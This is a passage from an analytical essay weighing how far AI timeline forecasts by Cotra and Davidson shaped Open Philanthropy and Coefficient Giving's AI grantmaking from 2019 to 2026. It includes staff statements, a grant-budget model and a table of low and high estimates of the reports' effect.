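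The best evidence that the reports had some effect is Berger's remark that recent AI progress had surprised some of his colleagues less than it surprised him. But he did not say where their expectations came from, and Karnofsky had held a version of them since 2016. Berger also did not say what Moskovitz and Tuna thought about timelines, although they had the final say on funding.

Cotra, the only one of the two forecasters who went on to run a grant programme, had a more direct influence. According to *Ajeya Cotra*, a biography published by Redwood Research, an AI safety lab on whose board she sits, her earlier work included forecasting, estimating the returns to funding different causes and thinking about how to divide the budget. Open Philanthropy therefore had one person working on both AI timelines and the division of its budget even before she became a grantmaker. 80,000 Hours described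 her as "very influential in AI circles" for her work on timelines and other subjects, though podcast hosts usually praise their guests.

### The explanation of September 2026

The most recent account relies most on timelines. In September 2026, Emily Oehlsen, who leads AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, said the organisation was speeding up because many experts now expected transformative AI sooner than before, possibly within a few years. She said her own timelines had also shortened, largely because of rapid progress in AI's capabilities, AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of AI companies, and her own daily use of AI.

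Her other reason was that a wave of new donors might be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more than one in two years, and spending now would prepare the field to use the later money well. This argument does not depend on when transformative AI arrives, and Coefficient Giving was increasing its global health and farm animal grants for the same reason.

She wrote the post while the spending was under way, but it also launched a programme to recruit founders, which gave her a reason to stress urgency. She didn't mention a forecasting report, and she had no obvious reason to hide the influence of one. By 2026 the news gave people plenty of reasons to expect transformative AI within a few years, even if they hadn't read Cotra or Davidson.

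A reader who took Cotra's medians or Davidson's priors literally in 2026 would have spent less urgently than Coefficient Giving did. Davidson's takeoff report, however, gives a reason to build organisations early, because a fast takeoff leaves little time to respond whenever it starts.

The reports may also have influenced the experts she was relying on. Other groups, including Epoch, now track the trends that Cotra used. Coefficient Giving recently gave Epoch $68 million over three years, more than twice its support over the previous four years. If the reports made this kind of forecasting respectable, they deserve some credit for forecasts that reached different conclusions. Nobody has measured this effect, and AI companies' rapid growth would have drawn attention to computing power anyway.

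### Effects that would not show in the totals

The reports could have mattered in ways that don't show up in grant totals, such as by protecting AI grants when assets fell. In the model of one grant budget, suppose that a report had raised the importance of the field, *k*, from 320 to 400 before the crash. After the market fall and the loss of FTX, the funder gives 200, the same as at the start, but without the report it would have given 160. A fifth of its giving therefore depends on the report.

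The ranked grant lists of December 2022 could test this. If the AI leads ranked their grants highly because they expected transformative AI soon, and wrote that down, the lists would show that the effect was real. The public evidence suggests otherwise, because Open Philanthropy also protected biosecurity under the same higher bar, and Berger's reasons for protecting the portfolio applied to both fields.

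The reports could also have moved money between kinds of AI work. A funder who expects transformative AI in 2030 will pay for safety tests and policy staff, while one who expects it in 2060 can pay for doctoral students, even if both spend the same amount. In spring 2026 a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving said that as the team's timelines became shorter, it put more effort into finding founders for organisations that didn't exist yet. This kind of grantmaking is slower, so shorter timelines can reduce how much each grantmaker gives, at least for a while. Claire Zabel's team, which began work in 2025, plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years, while the other AI teams hedge across a range of dates.

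Grant write-ups from before ChatGPT that relied on a particular report's argument would help show that the report caused such a change. The tests of AI agents that Cotra's team funded from late 2023 may reflect a report's influence, since they help show how close AI is to automating AI research, the threshold she had adopted in 2022. But language-model agents had also just become good enough to be worth testing, and another grantmaker might well have funded the same work. If funders who ignored the reports changed their grants in the same way at the same time, the reports probably weren't the cause.

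The reports may also have helped grantees to be ready when politicians became interested in AI in 2023. That effect would appear in laws or summits rather than in grant totals. Interviews with people who entered the field between 2020 and 2022, or their old grant applications, could show how many gave the reports as a reason. But Open Philanthropy had been preparing grantees since 2015, so the reports can explain only the work of people and organisations that began, or changed course, after its staff started reading drafts in about 2020.

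### How large the effect could have been

These statements roughly limit how much the reports could have affected Open Philanthropy's AI grants. On the most generous reading, Cotra's 2020 report alone raised the leaders' estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from Karnofsky's 10% to her 15%, and they wanted to spend in proportion to that chance. Grants would then have been a third lower without the report. At the other extreme, the report confirmed what the leaders already believed and changed no grants.

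| Period | AI grants | Least generous | Most generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | From about $40 million to about $100 million | None of the rise | About 55% of the rise, or $33 million |
| 2023 | Roughly flat, at about $60 million | None of the grants | A third of the grants, or $20 million |
| 2024 to 2026 | From $168 million to over $1 billion | None of the rise | A third of the rise, or about $280 million |

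The counts differ in scope, so the periods can't be joined into one series. The first amount is a rough estimate that covers several funders, and the second assumes that AI received half of Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk money in 2022. The share is larger in the first period because the report's effect began during it, whereas by the last period the report had already raised the starting amount.

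A factor of 1.5 is generous for several reasons. Karnofsky had written "at least" 10%, so 15% was compatible with what he already believed. He also thought AI would remain a focus area even if the chance by 2036 were negligible, so spending should rise proportionally less than that chance. GPT-3 came out before Cotra published and could have persuaded the leaders on its own. Davidson's 8% would have been a reason to spend slightly less.

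Cotra's 2022 estimate of 35%, three and a half times Karnofsky's figure, could support a larger factor, but Beckstead did not adopt her new dates, and the contest judges' estimates were mostly or entirely lower. Much of what Cotra had learned from AI progress by then was also available to everyone else.

It is hard to rule out that the reports account for 55% of the growth in grants before November 2022, because nobody at Open Philanthropy published a list of reasons for it. But the expectation of FTX money and the organisation's general expansion were also raising grants. Because causes multiply each other's effects, the shares credited to them can add up to more than 100%.

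In 2023 the staff limit makes the low end more likely, and the generous figure requires that grants would otherwise have fallen.

The upper limit for 2024 to 2026 assumes that a 2020 forecast still had its full effect six years later. This is possible if early grants built the organisations that could later use large grants. The effect could not have lasted through the leaders' beliefs alone, because by 2026 the leaders had seen AI agents write software and AI companies earn billions, and would have expected transformative AI soon without any report.
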